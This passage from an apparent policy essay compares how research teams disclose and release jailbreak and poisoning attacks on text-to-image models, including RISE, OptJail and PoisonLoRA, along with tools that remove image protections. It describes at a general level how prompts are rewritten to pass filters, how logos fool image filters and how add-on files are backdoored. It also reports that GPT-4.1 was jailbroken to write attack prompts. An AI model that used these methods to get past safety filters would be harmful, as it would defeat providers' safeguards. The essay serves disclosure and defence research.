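Which side is right depends partly on what artists would do without Glaze. Many illustrators get commissions by posting their work and would post it anyway. For them, even protection that stops only careless copiers is a small gain. An artist who posts high-resolution pictures only because of Glaze has more to lose. A survey of what artists posted before and after they began using it would help to settle this, and would be more useful to the two teams than another success rate.

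The cost argument also depends on how expensive removal is. It was stronger when attackers needed specialised software, and the February study weakened it considerably. Running an image editor on billions of pictures would still be expensive, so the argument may hold for bulk training, but it offers little reassurance to an artist whose imitator needs to clean only twenty.

### Why waiting cannot protect posted pictures

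A vendor uses a waiting period to prepare a fix and get it to users. The Glaze team can use the time to write a better version, but that won't protect copies of older pictures that others have already saved.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) described this problem for photographs in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. A person who alters a photograph has to choose the alteration before posting it. Someone who wants to train a facial recognition model can save the photograph and wait for a method that defeats the alteration, and the person who posted it cannot change the saved copy.

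Suppose a hypothetical artist has 200 protected pictures online and posts five more each week. If researchers find a way to remove the protection and wait 13 weeks to announce it, the artist will have posted another 65 pictures believing they were safe, and 265 will be exposed. If they announce it at once, 200 will be exposed, and the artist can decide what to do about the next 65.

If nobody else knows the method, waiting keeps the first 200 pictures safe for another 13 weeks. That could matter to an artist who is about to sell the rights to a series, but after the announcement all 200 are as exposed as they would have been without the delay. The delay also helps less as the attack becomes easier to discover.

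A short private notice can still be worthwhile. The Glaze team could use a week or two to check the result, correct mistakes and write a clear warning for users. It might also have a new version ready for artists to use on their next picture. Those are good reasons to wait a week or two, but researchers can't justify waiting 90 days on the grounds that a repair will eventually reach the old pictures.

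### The repairs that nobody hears about

The reported cases, which make companies look slow and their repairs look weak, are not a random sample. Testers and journalists are more likely to write about a company that ignored a report or announced a fix that failed than about one that fixed the flaw quickly.

This effect could be large. Suppose researchers report 100 flaws and companies properly repair 90 of them. The researchers publish accounts of five of the repairs and eight of the ten failures. Readers would then see a failure rate of 62% (8 of 13 cases), although the true rate was 10%.

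Companies probably do fix some flaws without announcing it. A possible example is SneakyPrompt, which had a published success rate of 57% on DALL·E 2 but failed when Kharlapenko and colleagues tried it on DALL·E 3. However, the newer model and the stricter judge could explain the whole drop. Even if OpenAI did block those prompts deliberately, it might have learned of them from its own monitoring or the published paper rather than from a private report.

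The public record can also make companies look better than they are. Some testers get no reply and give up without publishing anything, and others may agree to confidentiality in return for a bounty. These failures go unreported, as do repairs that companies make quietly, so companies do not necessarily do better than the record suggests.

The companies have most of the missing figures. They could publish how many reports about image tools they receive each year, how long it takes for a person to reply, and what share of reported attacks still work 90 days later. OpenAI already publishes how often its filters stop hostile prompts that it wrote itself, and it could run the same test on prompts that outsiders send in.

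## Release policies compared: attack code, defence code and data

Researchers have usually told the affected company about an attack by the time their paper appears, and they must decide what to release publicly. They may have an attack program, the prompts it generated, the resulting images, the criteria for judging those images, and sometimes a defence. These help different people, so a team can reasonably release some and withhold the rest.

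### What the teams chose

Kharlapenko and colleagues promise to publish the RISE pipeline, their local test setup, and the judging criteria for nudity, graphic violence and self-injury. They withhold the strategies the program discovered, the final prompts and the unsafe pictures. They also withhold the criteria for hate and suicide images, which they think have more potential for misuse.

Villa and colleagues put their code and data in a public archive but replaced each harmful prompt with a hash, a short string computed from the prompt's text. Anyone who already has a prompt can compute its hash and check that it matches, but nobody can recover an unknown prompt from its hash. Researchers who need the originals can ask for access to an encrypted copy.

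Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, describe a jailbreak that they prepare entirely on their own computers before sending it to the target. They promise to release the core method under a research-only licence. They withhold their lists of substitute wordings, the original unsafe prompts, and the scripts for commercial services, all of which verified researchers can request.

PoisonLoRA, the attack that hides harmful functions in add-on files, has the strictest release terms. Chen and colleagues will not publish the attack code, and they left the most effective settings out of the paper. They offer the code on request to verified researchers, academics and the security teams of model-sharing sites.

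*Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a jailbreak called OptJail. One part rewrites a blocked request until it passes the text filter, and another adds a safety logo to the picture to mislead the image filter. The team gave reviewers all its materials. It plans to give affected companies 90 days to respond before sharing the code and prompts with people who have an institutional affiliation and sign a research-use agreement.

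Pleimling and colleagues published their code, which uses ordinary image editors to remove protections from pictures. Grebe and colleagues promise to publish VETO, their program for protecting photographs, and its test set. Isbarov and colleagues, who studied attacks on AI agents on GitHub, released GitInject after the disclosure period.

| Study | Code | Prompts and pictures | Who can get the rest | Stated reason |
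|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kharlapenko and colleagues (RISE) | Public release promised | Final prompts and unsafe pictures withheld | No route offered | Helping defenders while limiting misuse |
| Villa and colleagues | Public | Hashes in place of harmful prompts | Researchers who ask | Precedent in earlier studies |
| Li and colleagues | Core method promised, under a research-only licence | Original prompts and word lists withheld | Verified researchers | Limiting misuse |
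| Chen and colleagues (PoisonLoRA) | Not public | Masked examples in the paper | Verified researchers and site security teams | Not arming attackers before defences exist |
| Chen and colleagues (OptJail) | Gated release promised | Prompts gated, pictures withheld | People with an affiliation and a signed agreement | Secrecy only slows rediscovery, and defenders need a test |
| Pleimling and colleagues | Public | Instructions to the editors printed in the paper | Everyone | None given, but they want future protections tested this way |
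| Grebe and colleagues (VETO) | Public release promised | Test set promised | Everyone | Supporting further research |

The openness of the two protection studies is easier to justify than it first looks. The attack by Pleimling and colleagues needs only an existing editor and a plain instruction. Anyone who has heard of it knows most of how to carry it out, so withholding the code would mainly inconvenience people who want to check the results.

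### Which promises readers can check

Villa's and Pleimling's teams had put their code online by the time their papers appeared. Most of the others promised a later release, often without giving a date. Kharlapenko and colleagues say they will release their pipeline "upon publication", but their September paper is a preprint. They may mean a later conference version, so the release is not necessarily overdue.

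The release condition for PoisonLoRA is even less definite. Chen and colleagues want to withhold the code from the public until sites have deployed defences, but they found no reliable detector and don't specify how good those defences must be. They also promised that, once the paper was accepted or somebody had proposed a defence, they would give the code to the conference's artifact evaluators, volunteers who check that a paper's materials work. The conference has accepted the paper, but giving evaluators the code doesn't make it public.

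The OptJail paper contradicts itself about releasing its unsafe pictures. The team writes in the ethics section that it will not release them, but in an appendix it offers them, along with the full set of prompts, through a private link to people who get in touch. It also points out that anyone with the prompts and the random seeds can regenerate the pictures, so withholding the files makes little difference once someone has been given access.

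Isbarov and colleagues tied their release to the end of a disclosure period, which is a better condition because readers can check whether the period is over. Other teams could likewise state a date on which they will either publish the material or explain why not.

### What withheld data costs other researchers

When researchers withhold attack code, others who rerun the attack have to check whether a failure comes from the attack or from their own copy of it. Kharlapenko and colleagues faced this problem when they reran earlier attacks. Their copies of SneakyPrompt and two similar methods came within a few percentage points of the published results on the original models, so the team could be fairly confident that the failures on DALL·E 3 were due to the attacks and not to the copies.

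It had no such assurance with JANUS, whose authors had not released the code or the starting prompts. The team wrote its own version and tried three sets of starting prompts. This version worked against a permissive filter but failed against a strict one and against DALL·E 3. The failure could mean that JANUS is weak, or that it depends on the unreleased prompts.

The second explanation is plausible because RPG-RT, another attack in the study, depended heavily on its starting prompts. When Kharlapenko and colleagues replaced its hand-written prompts with simpler ones, it never succeeded. For attacks like this, withholding the prompts hinders both misuse and fair checks more than withholding the code does.

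Released prompts, by contrast, make a quick check possible. DREAM published its prompts, and Kharlapenko and colleagues tried 2,048 of them on newer services. About 0.8% got past DALL·E 3, according to an automatic judge, and none worked on GPT-Image-2. The prompts came from tests on an older open-weight model, so they may never have suited these services. Either way, publishing them gave almost no help to people trying to abuse those two services.

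*RISE* is withholding the judging criteria for hate and suicide images, the two of its five categories on which human raters agreed least. This has a drawback too, because outsiders have the least information about the labels they have most reason to question. The release terms don't follow the success rates either. *RISE* is publishing the criteria for self-injury images, although these had the highest estimated success rate outside nudity.

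There is still a reason for caution, because these attacks learn from a judge's scores and a more accurate judge can make them more effective. But providers could use the judge's criteria to check finished pictures, so Kharlapenko and colleagues could share the hate and suicide criteria with providers and with researchers who want to recheck the labels.

Asking for withheld material also takes time and depends on goodwill. Villa and colleagues collected some of their test prompts from earlier papers and had to write to the authors for the rest. Their own hashes reduce this problem for the next team, because two groups can confirm they used the same prompt without either printing it. However, a hash only matches identical text, so changing one comma produces a completely different hash.

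### Releasing the defence without the attack

Researchers could publish only a defence, rather than deciding who may have the attack code. Users and providers could install it, without the release giving abusers a ready-made attack. Access would not need to be restricted, so a small company could use the defence without proving its identity.

Of these studies, VETO, by Grebe and colleagues, comes closest to a full release. They had no separate attack program to withhold, because the abuse they want to prevent takes only a photograph of someone, an open-weight editor and a typed request. Publishing their test set adds little risk, because the people in it are invented and the harmful requests contain no tricks for getting past a filter.

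The jailbreak researchers mostly described defences without building them, so they could not have released only a defence. The OptJail team suggests rewriting every user's prompt into a milder version, or hiding logos from the image filter. Chen and colleagues state that they did not aim to propose a comprehensive defence. A team that wants to release only a defence has to plan for it at the start, when it still has the budget to build one.

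#### Testing against a strong attack

A defence is hard to test without the attack it is meant to stop. Chen and colleagues trained a detector for poisoned add-on files on 200 clean files and 200 poisoned ones, which they could make because they had PoisonLoRA. An outsider without it would have to use earlier methods, which mostly failed to plant a working payload in these small files. Good results on files made with those methods would not show how well a detector works against PoisonLoRA.

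Pleimling and colleagues' attacks show how useful outside testing can be. They favoured protections whose makers had released code, trained models and data. One was VINE, an invisible watermark that looked promising because it alters the broad patterns of a picture as well as the fine detail. They found that trimming 0.7% from around the centre of a picture destroyed the watermark. VINE's makers can now work on that weakness, whereas a company that keeps its watermark private may not learn of a similar weakness until somebody exploits it.

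Having the attack does not guarantee a better defence. Pleimling and colleagues built their own attack into the process that creates two of the protections, to make the protective patterns harder to remove, but the editors still removed them. But without the attack program, the makers of the protections could not have tried this, and might have spent months improving something that an ordinary editor defeats.

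#### Rehearsing against a public detector

Publishing a detector also helps attackers, who can test prompts against it as often as they like without alerting anybody. The OptJail team refined its prompts on ShieldLM, a public text filter. The same prompts then got past GPT-4.1 on 97.0% of attempts and DeepSeek-V3 on 83.5% when those models were used as filters. These figures count accepted requests, some of which may have produced harmless pictures.

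Li and colleagues prepared their prompts using only public filters, then sent them to GPT-Image-2, which accepted 93.3%. With four pictures per prompt, one automatic detector judged that 26.7% of the prompts had produced something unsafe, and another judged that 40.0% had. The percentages are all multiples of 1/45, which suggests a small sample, but they show that prompts prepared offline can work on a hosted service.

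How well the attack transfers depends on whether the public filter resembles the deployed one. Li and colleagues repeated their preparation with one public filter at a time, either a simple classifier or a language model, and tested the resulting prompts on different filters of each type.

| Filter used for rehearsal | Prompts accepted by a simple classifier | Prompts accepted by a language-model filter |
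|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier only | 80.0% | 10.7% |
| Language model only | 66.0% | 43.3% |
| Both | 75.3% | 49.3% |

Practising only against a simple classifier does little to help an attacker get past a language-model filter. Releasing another filter of a familiar type therefore gives attackers little they don't already have, but the first public filter of a new type could help them considerably. A provider can limit the damage by retraining a public filter on its own data or by combining it with a private one.

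Public protection programs also give attackers training data. Anyone can run VETO on their own photographs to make as many pairs of protected and unprotected pictures as they want. The LightShed team trained its remover for Glaze and Nightshade on pairs made the same way with those programs. Keeping VETO private would prevent this, but it would also prevent people from using it to protect their photographs. It might not help much either, since Pleimling and colleagues did better with ordinary editors than earlier teams had done with removers trained on such pairs.

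#### When the paper is the recipe

Withholding the attack code achieves less if the paper explains how to write it. Li and colleagues withhold their word lists, but they publish the search procedure step by step with its settings, describe how they built the lists from public models, and show a dozen prompts before and after alteration. A competent programmer could build a similar attack from these details.

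Reviewers need some of this detail to judge whether a method works. Researchers can give the details to reviewers and affected companies in confidence and publish a shorter account. The OptJail team gave reviewers its programs, 200 successful prompts, the pictures, and the prompts from seven competing attacks, so that the reviewers could repeat the main comparison without rebuilding anything.

Private sharing lets only a few people confirm a result, and only once. Reviewers can't publish a follow-up or use the attack to test later filters. It can also shift risk to the reviewers. The OptJail team suggests that reviewers reproduce its DALL·E 3 results by running its scripts with their own accounts, which OpenAI could suspend for attempts to bypass its safeguards.

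### Attack code with the harmful part left out

Researchers can also publish an attack program without any component that can produce the harmful result. This works only if the missing component is difficult to supply. Setting the program to produce a teapot instead is not enough, because a user could change the setting back.

RISE would be hard to release this way because Kharlapenko and colleagues designed its search to work with any judging criterion, supplied as text. If they published the program with a criterion for pictures of dogs, an abuser could replace the text in an afternoon, although refining the new criterion until the search worked well would take longer.

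PoisonLoRA offers more scope for partial release, because the team trained the logo and phishing files on example pictures but made the gory and sexual ones with a separate, faster method. The team could publish only the training method, though an abuser could still try training with harmful example pictures.

A safer option would be to publish poisoned files but no program. Chen and colleagues could release a few hundred add-on files that make the image tool draw a harmless logo when the user types an ordinary word. Detector developers could train and test on realistic files, and nobody could use the files to plant a different payload. The main drawback is that detectors trained on one payload did worse on others, so site security teams would still need confidential access to some of the harmful payloads.

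### Rebuilding withheld code with AI

An abuser who can't program may be able to have an AI agent write the missing code from the paper. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents could reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. The best agent, which used a 2024 model, earned 21% of the available marks. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so that score is now better read as a minimum.

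It also understates what an abuser could do, because the agents earned marks for reproducing a paper's experiments and results. An abuser needs only one working version of the attack, so a failed comparison or a missing graph wouldn't matter.

With RISE, an abuser wouldn't have to rebuild any code, because the promised pipeline can search for new strategies to replace the ones the team withheld. The pipeline uses a publicly available language model with its safety training removed, and needs no further training. The two stages of the main test took 4,000 picture requests per service, which would cost $160 at a hypothetical price of 4 cents a picture. Withholding the strategies therefore protects a service from people who would paste in a ready-made prompt, but much less from someone willing to run the program and risk losing an account.

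Leaving settings out of a paper may not delay an abuser for long either. PoisonLoRA's method for gore took about 17 seconds per file, so someone could make files with 1,000 different combinations of settings in under five hours, not counting the time to test them. The logo method took about 25 minutes per file, so the same search would take 17 days on one computer. Omitting the settings therefore protects least against misuse of the gore method, which has the more harmful payloads.

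Commercial AI models may refuse to help with an attack, which should stop some people. But Kharlapenko and colleagues got GPT-4.1 to write prompts for some of the harder categories by wrapping the request in a jailbreak. For most of their tests, they used the model without safety training.

AI agents can rebuild attacks for defenders as well as abusers, so keeping attack code secret hinders defenders less but also does less to prevent abuse. Abusers can more easily check a rebuilt attack, because a forbidden picture shows that it works. When a defender's rebuilt attack fails, as happened with JANUS, the defender can't tell whether the filter is strong or the copy is bad. Defenders will therefore still need the original code after abusers can manage without it, which is an argument for sharing it with defenders privately even when publication is too risky.

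The OptJail team argues that keeping attacks private slows their rediscovery but does not prevent it, and treats this as a reason for controlled release. The delay is worthwhile for a hosted service, where even a few weeks may give the provider time to retrain a filter. With an open-weight model there is no repair to wait for, so the delay only postpones the misuse.

### Who gated release shuts out

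Access requirements can exclude the people with the most reason to test a safeguard. OptJail requires an institutional affiliation, which Reid Southen, the independent concept artist who tested Midjourney, could not have provided. The same rule would exclude a freelance security tester or an illustrator who wants to know whether a protection program works.

The word "verified" causes similar problems when nobody defines it. Li and colleagues offer their withheld material to verified researchers, and an engineer who maintains a filter at a small company may not count as one. Their research-only licence could also prevent a company from using the core code to improve a commercial filter, though an abuser can ignore the licence.

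When a paper's authors handle access requests themselves, access depends on their staying reachable. Students graduate, email addresses stop working, and a busy academic may not answer for months. The authors also decide who may test their own claims, and they have an interest in turning away critics. These problems can arise even when the authors act in good faith. A team that receives twenty requests from strangers has no easy way to tell which are honest.

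An abuser may still get access, since a university address is not evidence of good intentions, and once a single copy leaks, access can no longer be restricted. A signed agreement gives applicants something to lose, but it probably works best on people with careers to protect, who were already the least likely to misuse the material.

An independent archive could control access more fairly. It could judge applicants by what they plan to do and how they will store the files, accept a reference instead of an affiliation, and publish how many requests it received and refused. It could also keep the material available after the authors move to other work. For less dangerous items, Villa and colleagues' approach is better still, because everyone gets the code and most of the data, and only people who need the harmful prompts have to request them.

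### One decision from start to finish

OptJail is a useful case because it lists nearly all the material its authors had. The first step is to establish whom that material could harm and who could prevent the harm. The prompts help an abuser only against a filter the abuser can't delete, so the danger is to hosted services, including small ones that put a public filter such as ShieldLM in front of an open-weight model.

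The OptJail team plans to notify every closed-source provider whose filters it bypassed, starting with the DALL·E team. It should also notify the maintainers of the public filters, because small services rely on them for updates. The team should send these notices before releasing the paper. The public version of the paper still describes notification as a future step, so the 90-day embargo covers the code and the full prompt set but not the paper.

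The paper includes the team's instructions to the rewriting model, one blocked request and several rewrites of that request, including the one that succeeded. A reader with an ordinary language model could reconstruct much of the text attack from this material. It belongs in a confidential appendix for reviewers and providers, with a general description in the public paper.

The team can then decide about each item separately.

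| Item | Use to an abuser | Use to others | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring scripts and the result of every attempt | Little | Checking the reported rates | Publish with the paper |
| 200 successful prompts | Ready to paste into a hosted service | Testing whether a repair works | Providers at once, gated access after the embargo, hashes for everyone |
| Rewriting program | Writes new prompts | Testing future filters | Gated access |
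| Logo program | Helps pictures past image filters | Training filters to ignore logos | Gated access, plus public examples of harmless pictures with logos |
| Unsafe pictures | Harmful in themselves | Checking the judge | Reviewers and outside raters only |

Including a defence would improve this release. Adding logos raised the share of pictures that passed the image filter from 59.0% to 75.5%, so a program that hid the logos from the filter could lower that share by up to 16.5 percentage points. The team warns that finding logos reliably is difficult and that hiding too much could affect legitimate pictures. The team could test such a program against its own attack, publish it if it worked, and report how many harmless pictures it spoiled.

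The OptJail team should ask outsiders to confirm its DALL·E 3 result before lifting the access restrictions. The team reports that its attack works on DALL·E 3. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested GhostPrompt, a 2025 attack by Zixuan Chen, Hao Lin and others that also relies on dynamic optimisation, and it had no successes on DALL·E 3 according to their judge. The attacks may differ, or the two teams may define success differently. Giving Kharlapenko and colleagues the 200 prompts would help settle this.

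After 90 days, the team should rerun the same prompts the same number of times and compare the results. If most of them now fail, it can lift the restriction on the prompts. If they still work, it should publish the success rate without the prompts, tell the provider that it is doing so, and keep the prompts restricted for longer. This would bring the provider bad publicity without exposing its users to a ready-made attack.

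The team should also set a date, perhaps a year later, to review the restrictions. If the prompts no longer work on current services by then, it can publish them for researchers who want to compare attacks. The rewriting program should stay restricted for longer, because it can produce new prompts against whichever filter replaces the old one.
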